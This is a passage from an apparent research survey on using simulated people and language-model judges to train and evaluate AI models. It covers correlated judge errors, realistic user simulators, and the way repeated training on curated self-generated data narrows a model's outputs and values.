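Correlations of this size occur even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are logically related, and took the majority view of a hundred people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. By the same measure, people who judged the same kinds of items were equivalent to four to six independent judges.

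More capable judges still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. On a general benchmark, the models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On safety questions the correlation was 0.60, which made the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open judges had a correlation of only 0.21, but they were right far less often on the general benchmark.

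Neither study measured the correlation between personas of a single model, which is what matters for most simulated scenes. It may well be higher than the correlation between different models. Hossain and colleagues ran five of their models with two prompt formats each. On one dataset, two judges that shared a model had more strongly correlated errors than judges with different models, but on another theошибки were less strongly correlated. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. When many personas voted on which stories were most alike, the majority was right 1.4 to 5 percentage points more often than the average persona, so the personas' mistakes were not identical.

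Even independent errors would not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge's rating is off by the same amount $b$, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

Averaging over more judges can reduce the variance of the error but not a bias that all the judges share. Suppose they all rate polite refusals one point too high, and their other errors have a variance of 1. A single judge then has an expected squared error of 2. Averaging a hundred judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces it to about 1.6, and no number of judges can bring it below 1, whatever the correlation, because the shared bias remains. The correlation doesn't reveal this bias, because it measures only how the judges' errors vary together around their averages, so judges with uncorrelated errors could still all favour the same moral outlook.

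These formulas also require a right answer from which judges can deviate. For a contested moral question, one would instead have to compare each persona with the people it represents, as Ziaei and Occhipinti and colleagues did.

### Do human labels express real preferences?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judges often don't supply real values either, which would somewhat weaken the objection to simulated judges. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for it. Their answer can then depend on the wording of the question or on whatever comes to mind.

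Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. In one, a person rated the same exchange three times, at 10, 50 and 100, though it consisted only of a user saying "Hello" and a chatbot offering to help. In the other, a person gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 but gave a rewording of it a 0. These are extreme cases. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

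The less consistent raters also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so their noise does not simply average out. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This correlation could partly arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

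Ghafouri and colleagues' argument weakens the case for treating human labels as the standard, but it does little to support using simulated judges. A noisy rating by a person who dislikes being lied to is still some evidence about people. Consistency, the main test they propose, is much too easy for a language model to pass. With randomness switched off, a model will normally give the same text the same rating every time, whether or not the rating reflects anybody's values. They apply their criticism to language models that replace human raters too, since those models' ratings need to measure something stable.

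### Opinions and political standing

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that even a simulation that perfectly predicted what every affected person would say could not replace their participation, because people "possess not only opinions but political standing". A government that has to consult a community can't do so by asking a model what the community would say. Neuman calls simulated representation without a voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". People who take part can correct a false description of themselves, dispute how much weight their interests receive, or change their minds after hearing others. They can also refuse to agree, which a simulated resident can do only if the model generates a refusal.

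Neuman is nevertheless hopeful about what models could contribute. John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Nobody can forget these things. A language model has no class or race of its own but has learned from the writings of many kinds of people, so its judgments might offer what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". But they might reflect only the views of the educated, English-speaking institutions that produce much of its training text, or the cautious language that post-training rewards.

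To distinguish impartial reasoning from learned associations, Neuman suggests inventing groups with unfamiliar names and varying which one is worst off. A model that reasons impartially should protect the worst-off group each time. One could also reverse familiar roles, making a historically dominant group the poorest. If the model still favors the group that usually receives sympathy, it is repeating a learned association. Researchers could run the same tests on simulated judges before training a model on their verdicts.

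For chatbots, the argument about participation carries little weight when the answer is obvious, such as whether bank employees want to be robbed. It carries more weight when a company decides how a model used by millions of people should discuss religion, or whose interests it should favour in a dispute between tenants and landlords. Human preference data do not settle these questions either, since the roughly 40 contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT had no mandate to speak for anyone else.

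## Can the simulated people be made more like real ones?

Assistant training makes a model patient, clear and cooperative, unlike many real users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, in which agents use software tools to help customers. The agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users and 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the users. An agent trained with such simulators succeeds too easily and gets too little practice with people who leave out information.

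Researchers have tried to make simulated people more realistic using data from real people, such as conversations, ratings, survey answers and life stories. For training, though, this realism is useful only if the trained model does better with real users, and few researchers have tested whether it does.

### A test with 283 people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, several times, changing only the simulated user. The usual kind of simulator is a model given a goal and instructions to role-play a human. One improved version started from a real user's first message, and another added personas, such as an impatient user. For the last simulator, they fine-tuned the same model on what people had written in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two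 other language models scored every finished conversation, and the assistant learned from the scores through GRPO.

The 283 participants then wrote a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, picking the better reply at each turn for at least five turns. The table also gives results on WildBench, where three language models judged answers to 1,024 tasks from WildChat conversations that were not used in training.

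| Simulated user during training | Wins over starting model, WildBench | Wins over starting model, real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, with a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing, with personas | 61.3% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with real people, training with the ordinary role-player was no better than no training. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear gain, even though the simulator had not learned from these participants' messages. However, the participants did only writing tasks.

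Tests that used only the role-playing model as the user could easily have missed this failure. In those tests, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. Most of the methods in earlier sections rely on models that role-play from prompts, and their developers often tested them with similar models.

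A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant. More capable models write more fluently than many real users do. But increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%.

The human data in this experiment affected only what the simulated users wrote. Language models still decided which conversations were good. Suh and colleagues therefore showed that realistic users are better practice partners, but they did not show that such users supply better values. The WildChat messages date from 2023 and 2024, and people may behave differently with an assistant that has changed through training.

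*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports another test with people, this time of an assistant trained with imperfect simulated users to ask about unclear requests. Some of what the assistant learned carried over to human participants. But they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, and the simulator's simple model of impatience could not explain why. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and suggest building this into future simulators.

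### Learning what users leave unsaid

Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a simulator with versions of 4 and 9 billion parameters, in three stages. It first learned to write the next human message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations. It then learned to write a private thought before each message by training on 2,155 conversations in which users had also recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply.

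The last stage was reinforcement learning on many simulation tasks, including one that required difficult behaviour in customer-service conversations. GPT-5.6 had sorted the difficult behaviour in the 2,155 conversations into 13 types. By far the most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others were adding requirements late, insisting on a false premise, and belittling the assistant. The reward for showing an assigned behaviour is

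$$r = \frac{2.0\,e + 1.5\,p + 1.0\,n + 0.5\,c}{5}$$

where $e$ scores whether the behaviour occurs, $p$ its timing, $n$ how natural it seems, and $c$ whether it fits the facts of the case. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a performance that is perfect except for contradicting the customer's records still earns 0.9. GPT-5.5 was the judge, so this stage partly teaches GPT-5.5's idea of a difficult customer.

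The 9-billion-parameter version nevertheless resembled real users more closely than the commercial models did in several ways. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated and real conversations on features such as style and pacing, it matched the real ones 94.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. On τ-bench, the agent's success rates differed from those with real users by an average of 6.9 percentage points across difficulty levels when MIMESIS played the user, and by 18.8 points when GPT-5.5 did. But on another benchmark, a judge could still distinguish MIMESIS's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 5.

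Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 versus 26.1. Its average rose to 31.1 when a coaching model also used the simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write notes on how to improve each reply.

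No real users took part in that comparison. A benefit for real users is plausible because, in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, tests with unfamiliar simulators agreed with the human study. Nobody has shown this benefit for MIMESIS.

### Models that were never assistants

In the Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that developers have been wrong to start from models trained as assistants. A pretrained model has learned from text by hundreds of millions of people and can continue it in many voices. Assistant training then suppresses much of the ambiguity and variety that real users show. In the survey experiments in the previous section, supervised fine-tuning likewise halved the spread of simulated answers.

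A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to play someone, so Kang gives it a life story to continue. The model first writes thousands of first-person backstories in response to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". A program then estimates each narrator's likely traits and pairs real survey respondents with suitable backstories. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_l = t_l)$$

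where $t_l$ is the respondent's $l$-th trait and $P(d_l = t_l)$ is the probability that the narrator shares it. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, in her thirties with probability 0.5 and a graduate with probability 0.6, the weight for a respondent with all three traits is 0.27.

Apart from pretraining text, the method needs only the demographic profile of the people it simulates. Kang compared the simulated answers with a large American opinion survey whose answers were not used in the backstories. The simulated answers came closer to the real distribution of opinions than those from earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups.

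Kang also proposes *Tandem Models*, in which a pretrained model writes several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model picks one. This can keep a conversation coherent, but the picks may reintroduce some of the instruction-tuned model's preferences.

The dissertation treats training assistants with these simulators as a future application, so it does not test such assistants with real users either. The study by Suh and colleagues, which Kang co-authored, also lacks this test. Their successful simulator began as an instruction-tuned model, which suggests that training on enough human conversation can reverse much of the damage from instruction tuning.

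### Written feedback from model judges

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, start from the observation that a score of 0.6 does not tell a simulator whether it was too polite or too predictable. Their simulator, Ditto, has 8 billion parameters and learns as follows:

1. Ditto plays its part, for example a chef selling something to a customer with a limited budget.
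2. A language model scores the attempt and writes a critique. It might object that the chef kept repeating himself and sounded theatrical.
3. Ditto tries again with the critique in its prompt.
4. GRPO compares all the first and second attempts with one another and reinforces the better ones, so that Ditto later needs no critique.

The ten training tasks draw on human material such as chatbot conversations, novels and pupils' mistakes in mathematics, along with some generated examples. People do not judge the model's attempts. Training raised Ditto's average score on held-out examples from 0.53 to 0.73. A model trained on scores alone reached 0.68 and was worse at keeping characters' secrets. In the later comparison by Phan and colleagues, Ditto matched real conversations 71.3% of the time on RealUserSim, compared with 44.4% for an untrained model of similar size. Claude Opus 5 scored higher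 than Ditto.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues also cite a theoretical guarantee that averaging across a jury of model judges makes the feedback less noisy. They acknowledge that the guarantee rests on an idealisation, that the judges' errors are uncorrelated. As the previous section described, even models from different companies make correlated errors. The experiments were even further from the ideal because GPT-5 nano was the judge for nine of the ten tasks. None of the experiments involved training an assistant with Ditto and testing it on real users.

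### Imitating one rater at a time

A simulated judge could also be based on a particular person's past decisions. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator made 100 judgments per criterion and could choose either answer or remain neutral. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud.

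To simulate an annotator, a model receives up to eight of that person's judgments as examples. It first predicts whether the person would have a preference, then which answer they would prefer. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by the time of the study.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 58.1% of new harmlessness judgments correctly when given eight examples and the spoken reasons, compared with 48.2% without examples. For helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. Averaged over all models and settings, the gains were 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Records of clicks and reading time were easier to collect than reasons, but they usually made the predictions worse.

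Another annotator's examples worked less well, so the examples did convey something about the individual. But across the settings, the method did not reliably beat always predicting the person's own most common choice. The results are least encouraging when annotators disagree with the majority, which is when simulating individuals would be most valuable. Such disagreement occurred on 20% to 23% of items, and the method predicted the annotator's choice on them about 36% of the time. A prediction based on the majority would always be wrong on these items, but a random guess among three options would be right a third of the time.

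People who often disagreed with others were also harder to simulate overall. A panel built this way would therefore represent conventional raters better than dissenters. He and colleagues tested the method on new items but not new people, because it needs examples from everyone it imitates. They did not train a model on the simulated judgments.

### Two hours of someone's life

Interviews can provide much richer information. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults, for about two hours each, on their childhood, work, family and views on society. A language model then received a person's transcript and predicted how that person would answer survey questions. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, which showed how consistently they answered.

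The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. The table gives the share of General Social Survey answers that matched the person's own.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
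| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulating people from a demographic profile was hardly better than giving everyone the same answer, but using an interview closed almost half of the gap to people's consistency with their own answers. Simulations given only a random fifth of the interview transcript still scored 67.1%. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5 27B, passed a test on people whose answers were not in its training data, though it still needed their interviews.

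People often credit these simulations with 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' raw accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own answers. This calculation also makes weak methods look better. With the revised figures, interviews score $69.4/79.5 \approx 87\%$, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%.

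The richer information also made the simulated population more varied. Its answers had 70% of the human spread with demographic profiles and 87% with interviews and surveys together. The simulated people's political views still matched their ideology more closely than real people's do.

The simulated people have two weaknesses that matter for training. In games with real money, the interviews did not improve predictions of what people did, possibly because people describe their values without showing how they act on them. The simulated people also overreacted in five psychology experiments. The typical effect was 8.2 times as large as in real people when the simulations used demographic profiles, and 4.9 times as large when they used interviews and surveys. A model trained on such reactions might learn to react strongly to differences in wording that real people barely notice.

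Park and colleagues did not train an assistant on the simulated people's judgments. A developer who wanted to would need new interviews, because the original participants agreed only to academic use. New interviews could be affordable, since the original participants received $60 each for the interview, surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total.

### Why a lifelike person can be a bad judge

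Real people can be prejudiced, mistaken or unfair, and a faithful simulation has to reproduce that. Kang's simulated Americans favour their own party when sharing out money and exaggerate the other party's hostility, as people in the original studies did. But if they rated a chatbot's answers about political opponents, training on those ratings would reward the same favouritism.

A realistic user who insists on a false premise may likewise prefer an assistant that agrees. MIMESIS would be good for practising such a conversation, but its simulated satisfaction would be a poor reward. On the survey question about wife-beating, a more faithful simulation of Kenyan respondents would give approving answers more often than the model that always answered "never". A researcher who studies attitudes needs that accuracy, but a developer who uses the answers to train an assistant has to decide whether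 approval should count.

In the formula by Sel and colleagues, better simulation can improve the estimate of $u_i$, how person $i$ fares or reacts, but it doesn't determine $\mathrm{Agg}$, the rule that combines everyone's interests. Suppose 600 of 1,000 simulated residents like a hostile answer about a planned refugee hostel, and 400 find it threatening. A majority vote rewards the answer, while a rule that protects those worst affected rejects it. A more accurate simulator might change 600 to 580, but someone would still have to choose between the two rules.

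Accuracy also does not give a simulation the political standing that Neuman describes. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, similarly says that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but that a core point of polling is to ask real people.

Suh and colleagues avoided part of the problem by separating the simulated user from the judge. The user could be vague or unreasonable without deciding what counted as a good reply, although two other language models then made that decision. In Stable Alignment, the simulated people's ratings are the training signal, so making those people more lifelike would bring their prejudices into the reward unless someone first decided which of their reactions should count.

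## Do a model's values narrow when the cycle is repeated?

A prejudice in the reward does more damage if developers repeat the training, because each round begins with the leanings that the last one left behind. Three processes can then make the model's answers more alike:

- *Sampling loss.* A model that learns from a limited number of its own answers forgets those that happened not to come up.
- *Return to the prior.* When learners teach one another in a chain, each fills gaps with its own expectations, which gradually replace what the first one taught.
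- *Selection.* A judge decides which answers to keep, and its preferences add up from round to round.

### Sampling loss

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a moral question express a minority view, and the next model learns from ten of these answers. The ten may include four with the minority view, or only one, and the next model starts from that share. No judge is involved, so the share is as likely to drift in favour of the minority view as against it. But once it reaches 0% or 100%, it can't recover. If $s_t$ is the share after $t$ rounds and each round uses $n$ answers, the expected variety shrinks as follows:

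$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_t(1-s_t)\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^t s_0(1-s_0)$$

Ten rounds with ten answers each remove 65% of the variety, while ten rounds with a thousand answers each remove only 1%. Developers can therefore limit this loss by generating more answers per round.

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) showed a language model losing diversity as it learned from its own output over many generations. Its outputs became correct more often but more similar to one another. Even when the share of generated data added in each generation was only 25%, the outputs lost all diversity within 50 generations.

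### Return to the prior

The classic result on chains of learners comes from research on how languages evolve. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners who each see examples $d$ produced by the previous learner, choose a hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h \mid d)$, and produce examples for the next. All of them share a prior $p(h)$, which describes how plausible they find each hypothesis before they see any examples. The chain eventually produces hypotheses in the proportions of this prior, whatever the first learner believed. The reason is that

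$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = p(h)$$

so once one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, the next generation's do too.

For example, a community might start with everyone believing that white lies are always wrong. Each newcomer considers this strict view 20% likely in advance and hears one remark, which reflects the speaker's view 90% of the time. The share of learners who hold the strict view falls to 63% after one generation, 43% after two and 23% after five, and eventually settles at 20%. If newcomers heard more remarks, the share would fall more slowly but still settle at 20%.

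A chain of this kind loses the first learner's particular mixture of views, but it doesn't necessarily lose variety, which a learner with a varied prior can even restore. The result also depends on learners choosing hypotheses in proportion to their probability. If the newcomers considered the strict view only 5% likely and always adopted the most probable hypothesis, a single remark would never convince them, and the view would disappear in one generation.

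Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction with people who learned mathematical relationships from one another's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), these people ended up with rising straight lines within four generations, whatever examples they started from. The 2026 paper applies the theory to language models fine-tuned on their own output. It also cites evidence that learners trained by gradient methods, as language models are, behave similarly although they don't follow Bayes' rule.

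*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) runs such chains through prompts, without training, to find what a model assumes in advance. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports that another 2024 study found chains gradually amplified subtle biases in language models, and argues that content in such a chain slowly adapts to the preferences of models rather than people.

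If developers train a fresh copy of the same starting model on simulated scenes in every round, the setup resembles the theorem's, and the model's original expectations should gradually return. If each round instead continues from the last round's weights, those expectations change, and the theorem no longer predicts where the chain will end.

### Selection by a single judge

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a judge selects the training data. In each round, the model produces $K$ candidates, and the judge picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

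$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model from ordinary preference training. The next model learns to reproduce the chosen answers, and the theory assumes that it does so perfectly. With very many candidates, the probability of an answer changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big]}$$

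The denominator is the same for every answer, so each round multiplies the ratio between two answers by $e$ to the power of their difference in reward. If the answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the ratio after ten rounds is

$$\big(e^{0.5}\big)^{10} = e^{5} \approx 148$$

A judge with this preference would choose the better answer in only 62% of direct comparisons. After ten rounds, the model gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

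| Rounds | Share of the preferred answer, very many candidates | Share of the preferred answer, two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 93% |

Choosing between only two candidates slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average approaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero, so in the end the model gives only answers with the highest reward.

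They also found that, with very many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$ for drifting from the starting model. Ten rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.1$ and a hundred to $\beta = 0.01$. A developer may use the same cautious settings in every round and still end up with a model that hardly resembles the original.

Answers can still differ when the variance in reward is zero, because those that share the top score keep their original proportions. A judge that scored two moral views equally would therefore preserve their balance, however often the cycle ran. But the scores have to be almost exactly equal. A difference in reward of 0.05, which no developer would notice, turns an even split into 62 to 38 after ten rounds and 99 to 1 after a hundred.

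A judge can also create an imbalance without preferring either view. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. In every round they generated 50,000 images and used a reward to select 2,500 to keep. When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced only aeroplanes. They then rewarded confidence in any class, which favours none of them explicitly. The classes' shares of the generated images still became more and more unequal, because some classes are easier for the classifier to recognise. Likewise, a simulated judge that rewards clear and confident answers could suppress moral views that people usually express with hesitation.

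### Adding data from outside the loop

The usual remedy is to mix the selected answers with fixed data in every round. Let $\tilde{p}_t$ be the distribution of the selected answers, $p_{\text{ref}}$ that of the fixed data, and $\lambda$ the amount of selected data for each unit of fixed data. The next model is then

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\tilde{p}_t$$

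In the example with a reward difference of 0.5, suppose the fixed data contain both answers equally often and the judge chooses among very many candidates.

| Fixed data in each round | Final share of the preferred answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 61% |

Even a small amount of fixed data prevents the less popular answer from disappearing. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the reward still ends up higher than it started, and that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if selected answers make up less than $1/K$ of the total, where $K$ is the number of candidates per choice. That limit is half for two candidates and a tenth for ten. The guarantee is conservative, since the table shows stability at much higher shares. In the image experiment, a mixture with one-third selected images kept the classes about equal while the average reward rose and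 then levelled off.

The fixed data can come from people or from saved answers that the starting model gave. Saved answers preserve the model's initial variety, but they can't add views it never expressed. In MATRIX, people wrote the questions and the model wrote the answers, so reusing the questions keeps the topics varied but doesn't help keep the values varied.

### Several judges who disagree

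Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, showed that variety can survive without outside data if judges with different preferences take turns. For each choice, the program picks reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and reward $r_2$ otherwise. Let $w_1(x)$ be the factor by which one round of selection with $r_1$ alone would multiply the probability of answer $x$, and $w_2(x)$ the same for $r_2$. When the judges take turns, the factor is the weighted average

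$$q\,w_1(x) + (1-q)\,w_2(x)$$

Under certain conditions, the model settles on a mixture of the answers that each reward favours, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$.

The strength of the preferences is crucial. Suppose judges who prefer answer A make 70% of the choices, judges who prefer answer B make 30%, and each side gives its favourite $\Delta$ points more. When B is rare, each round multiplies its share by

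$$0.7\,e^{-\Delta} + 0.3\,e^{\Delta}$$

B survives only if this number is above 1, which requires $\Delta$ above about 0.85. Solving the rule for the share it leaves unchanged gives B's final share.

| Strength of preference, $\Delta$ | Final share of B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 28% |
| Very large | 30% |

A minority with a mild preference therefore loses everything, even though it makes almost a third of the choices.

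The proof by Falahati and colleagues also requires that each side's favourite answers differ, that both occur at the start, and that all other answers become less common. A good compromise violates the last condition. Suppose two equally influential groups each prefer their own answer to the other's by 3 points, and both rate a compromise only 0.5 points below their favourite. The compromise spreads until neither original answer remains. In a simulation with two peaks, Falahati and colleagues likewise saw the distribution merge into a single compromise when the two rewards were highest at points close together. That may be fine for planning a holiday, but a model trained this way might no longer be able to explain what either side believed.

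They interpret the mixture as a fair bargain. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the average rewards of the two sides, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ what each would get if the model gave only the other side's favourites. Among all mixtures of the two sets of favourites, the one with proportions $q$ and $1-q$ maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)^{q}\,(u_2 - d_2)^{1-q}$$

This is a weighted version of Nash's bargaining solution, but here the result doesn't depend on how much each side has at stake. A mixture that gives the first side a share $\alpha$ always gives it a fraction $\alpha$ of its possible gain, so the formula reduces to maximising $\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$. The result is fair only if the developer chooses fair weights.

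Experiments support the idea but also show that the balance is fragile. Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with judges that favoured different classes and measured entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.3 if all ten classes are equally common. Entropy fell to 0.03 with one judge, but was 1.10 with two judges of equal influence and 1.69 with five. When influence was split 70:30 between two judges, the images favoured by the judge with less influence practically vanished, and entropy was only 0.04, whereas a 70:30 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61.

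They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 texts, a judge selected some of them, and the model was trained on those with SFT. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Alternating between the two kept both competitive. It also kept the wording more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single judge. They did not track the model's positions on contested questions.

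### Do one model's personas count as several judges?

Falahati and colleagues distinguish judges who have different preferences from judges who share one preference and differ only by random noise. Noise around a shared preference leads to a single peak, as with one judge. Personas played by one model could be either type, and which type they are probably varies from question to question.

The rule for rare answers suggests a test. Let $q_i$ be the share of choices that persona $i$ makes, and $d_i$ how many points more it gives the rare answer than the common one. The rare answer gains ground only if

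$$\sum_i q_i\,e^{d_i} > 1$$

If nine of ten equally influential personas prefer the common answer by 0.2, the rare answer's survival depends on the tenth. If the tenth prefers the rare answer by 0.5, the sum is 0.90 and the rare answer disappears. If it prefers the rare answer by 1, the sum is 1.01 and the rare answer just survives. At least one persona has to prefer the rare answer quite strongly, not merely dislike it less than the others do.

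The evidence on simulated survey answers makes it doubtful that simulated people would supply varied rewards on the questions where variety matters most. A model that gives almost the same answer for every Nigerian respondent would also give almost the same reward, whichever respondent it was simulating.

Most of the methods also combine the characters' reactions before using them. Stable Alignment feeds all the peers' comments into one revision, MATRIX summarises the harms to everyone in a scene, and El and Zou kept the message that most characters preferred. This creates a single standard, however much the characters disagree. Suppose the characters split 70:30 and both sides feel equally strongly. The majority's answer always has the higher average score, so the minority's answer disappears. If the minority cares more than about 2.3 times as much, its answer scores higher and the majority's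 disappears instead. The result by Falahati and colleagues would apply only if one randomly chosen persona decided each case, and none of these methods works that way.

### Hostile judges and neighbouring models

The mechanism that protects a minority view can also protect a harmful one, because a strong preference can count for much more than its share of the choices. Suppose 80% of choices come from judges who prefer an honest answer to a manipulative one by 0.5, and 20% from judges who prefer the manipulative one by 3. By the same rule, the manipulative answer ends up with 47% of the total.

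Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied this problem for platforms whose competitors send malicious users to choose bad outputs. If a fraction $\varphi$ of choices follows a hostile reward $\tilde{r}$, the average of $e^{r}$ changes in one round by

$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde{r}})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde{r}}]}$$

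when there are very many candidates. The first term is never negative. The second is positive if the two rewards tend to favour the same answers, in which case the model keeps improving despite the interference. If they favour opposite answers, the second term can outweigh the first, and Wei and Zhang show that adding real data does not guarantee a recovery.

A simulated judge can have this effect without being malicious if its errors go against people's preferences, as they did in the haggling experiment, where GPT-4 favored offers of social media promotion.

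Models can also influence one another, since text by one often ends up in another's training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each learn from real data, their own output and the other's. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. But having people select more of one model's data doesn't always bring that model closer to their preferences. The selection changes what the other model learns, and the other model's output then returns to the first as training data. This feedback can weaken or reverse the benefit of the selection.

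In Stable Alignment, influence runs only from OpenAI's models to the small LLaMA model. It would run both ways if the small model's answers later entered the training data for the agents' next version.

### What repeated training has done to language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model wrote answers, judged them and trained on its judgments. Over three rounds, it got better at both following instructions and judging answers. The researchers left safety evaluation and the limits of repeated training for later work.

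*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the model itself. With this reward, the rule by Ferbach and colleagues would square every answer's probability each round and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. A minority answer with a 30% share would fall to 16%, then 3%, then 0.1%.

The rule applies to exact texts, however, not to the views they express. Suppose a majority view accounts for 60% of answers, in six equally common wordings, and a minority view for 40%, in two. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities raises the minority view's share to 57%, because each of its wordings was more common, so this kind of cycle favours views that are usually expressed in the same few wordings.

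In several experiments, outputs became less varied over repeated rounds. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trained a model to absorb new information and counted how many of every hundred completions were distinct. In one version, the count fell from 82 after the second round to 5 after the fourth, and in another from 85 to 33. Accuracy rose slightly in both, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. *DIVE* (2025) selects training data for diversity as well as quality. Its outputs stayed more varied than those of ordinary repeated self-improvement on all six measures, and the difference grew with each round.

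These measures concern wording and solutions, which can vary independently of values. For example, a model can condemn euthanasia in many different wordings, or defend it in one response and reject it in another using nearly identical sentences.

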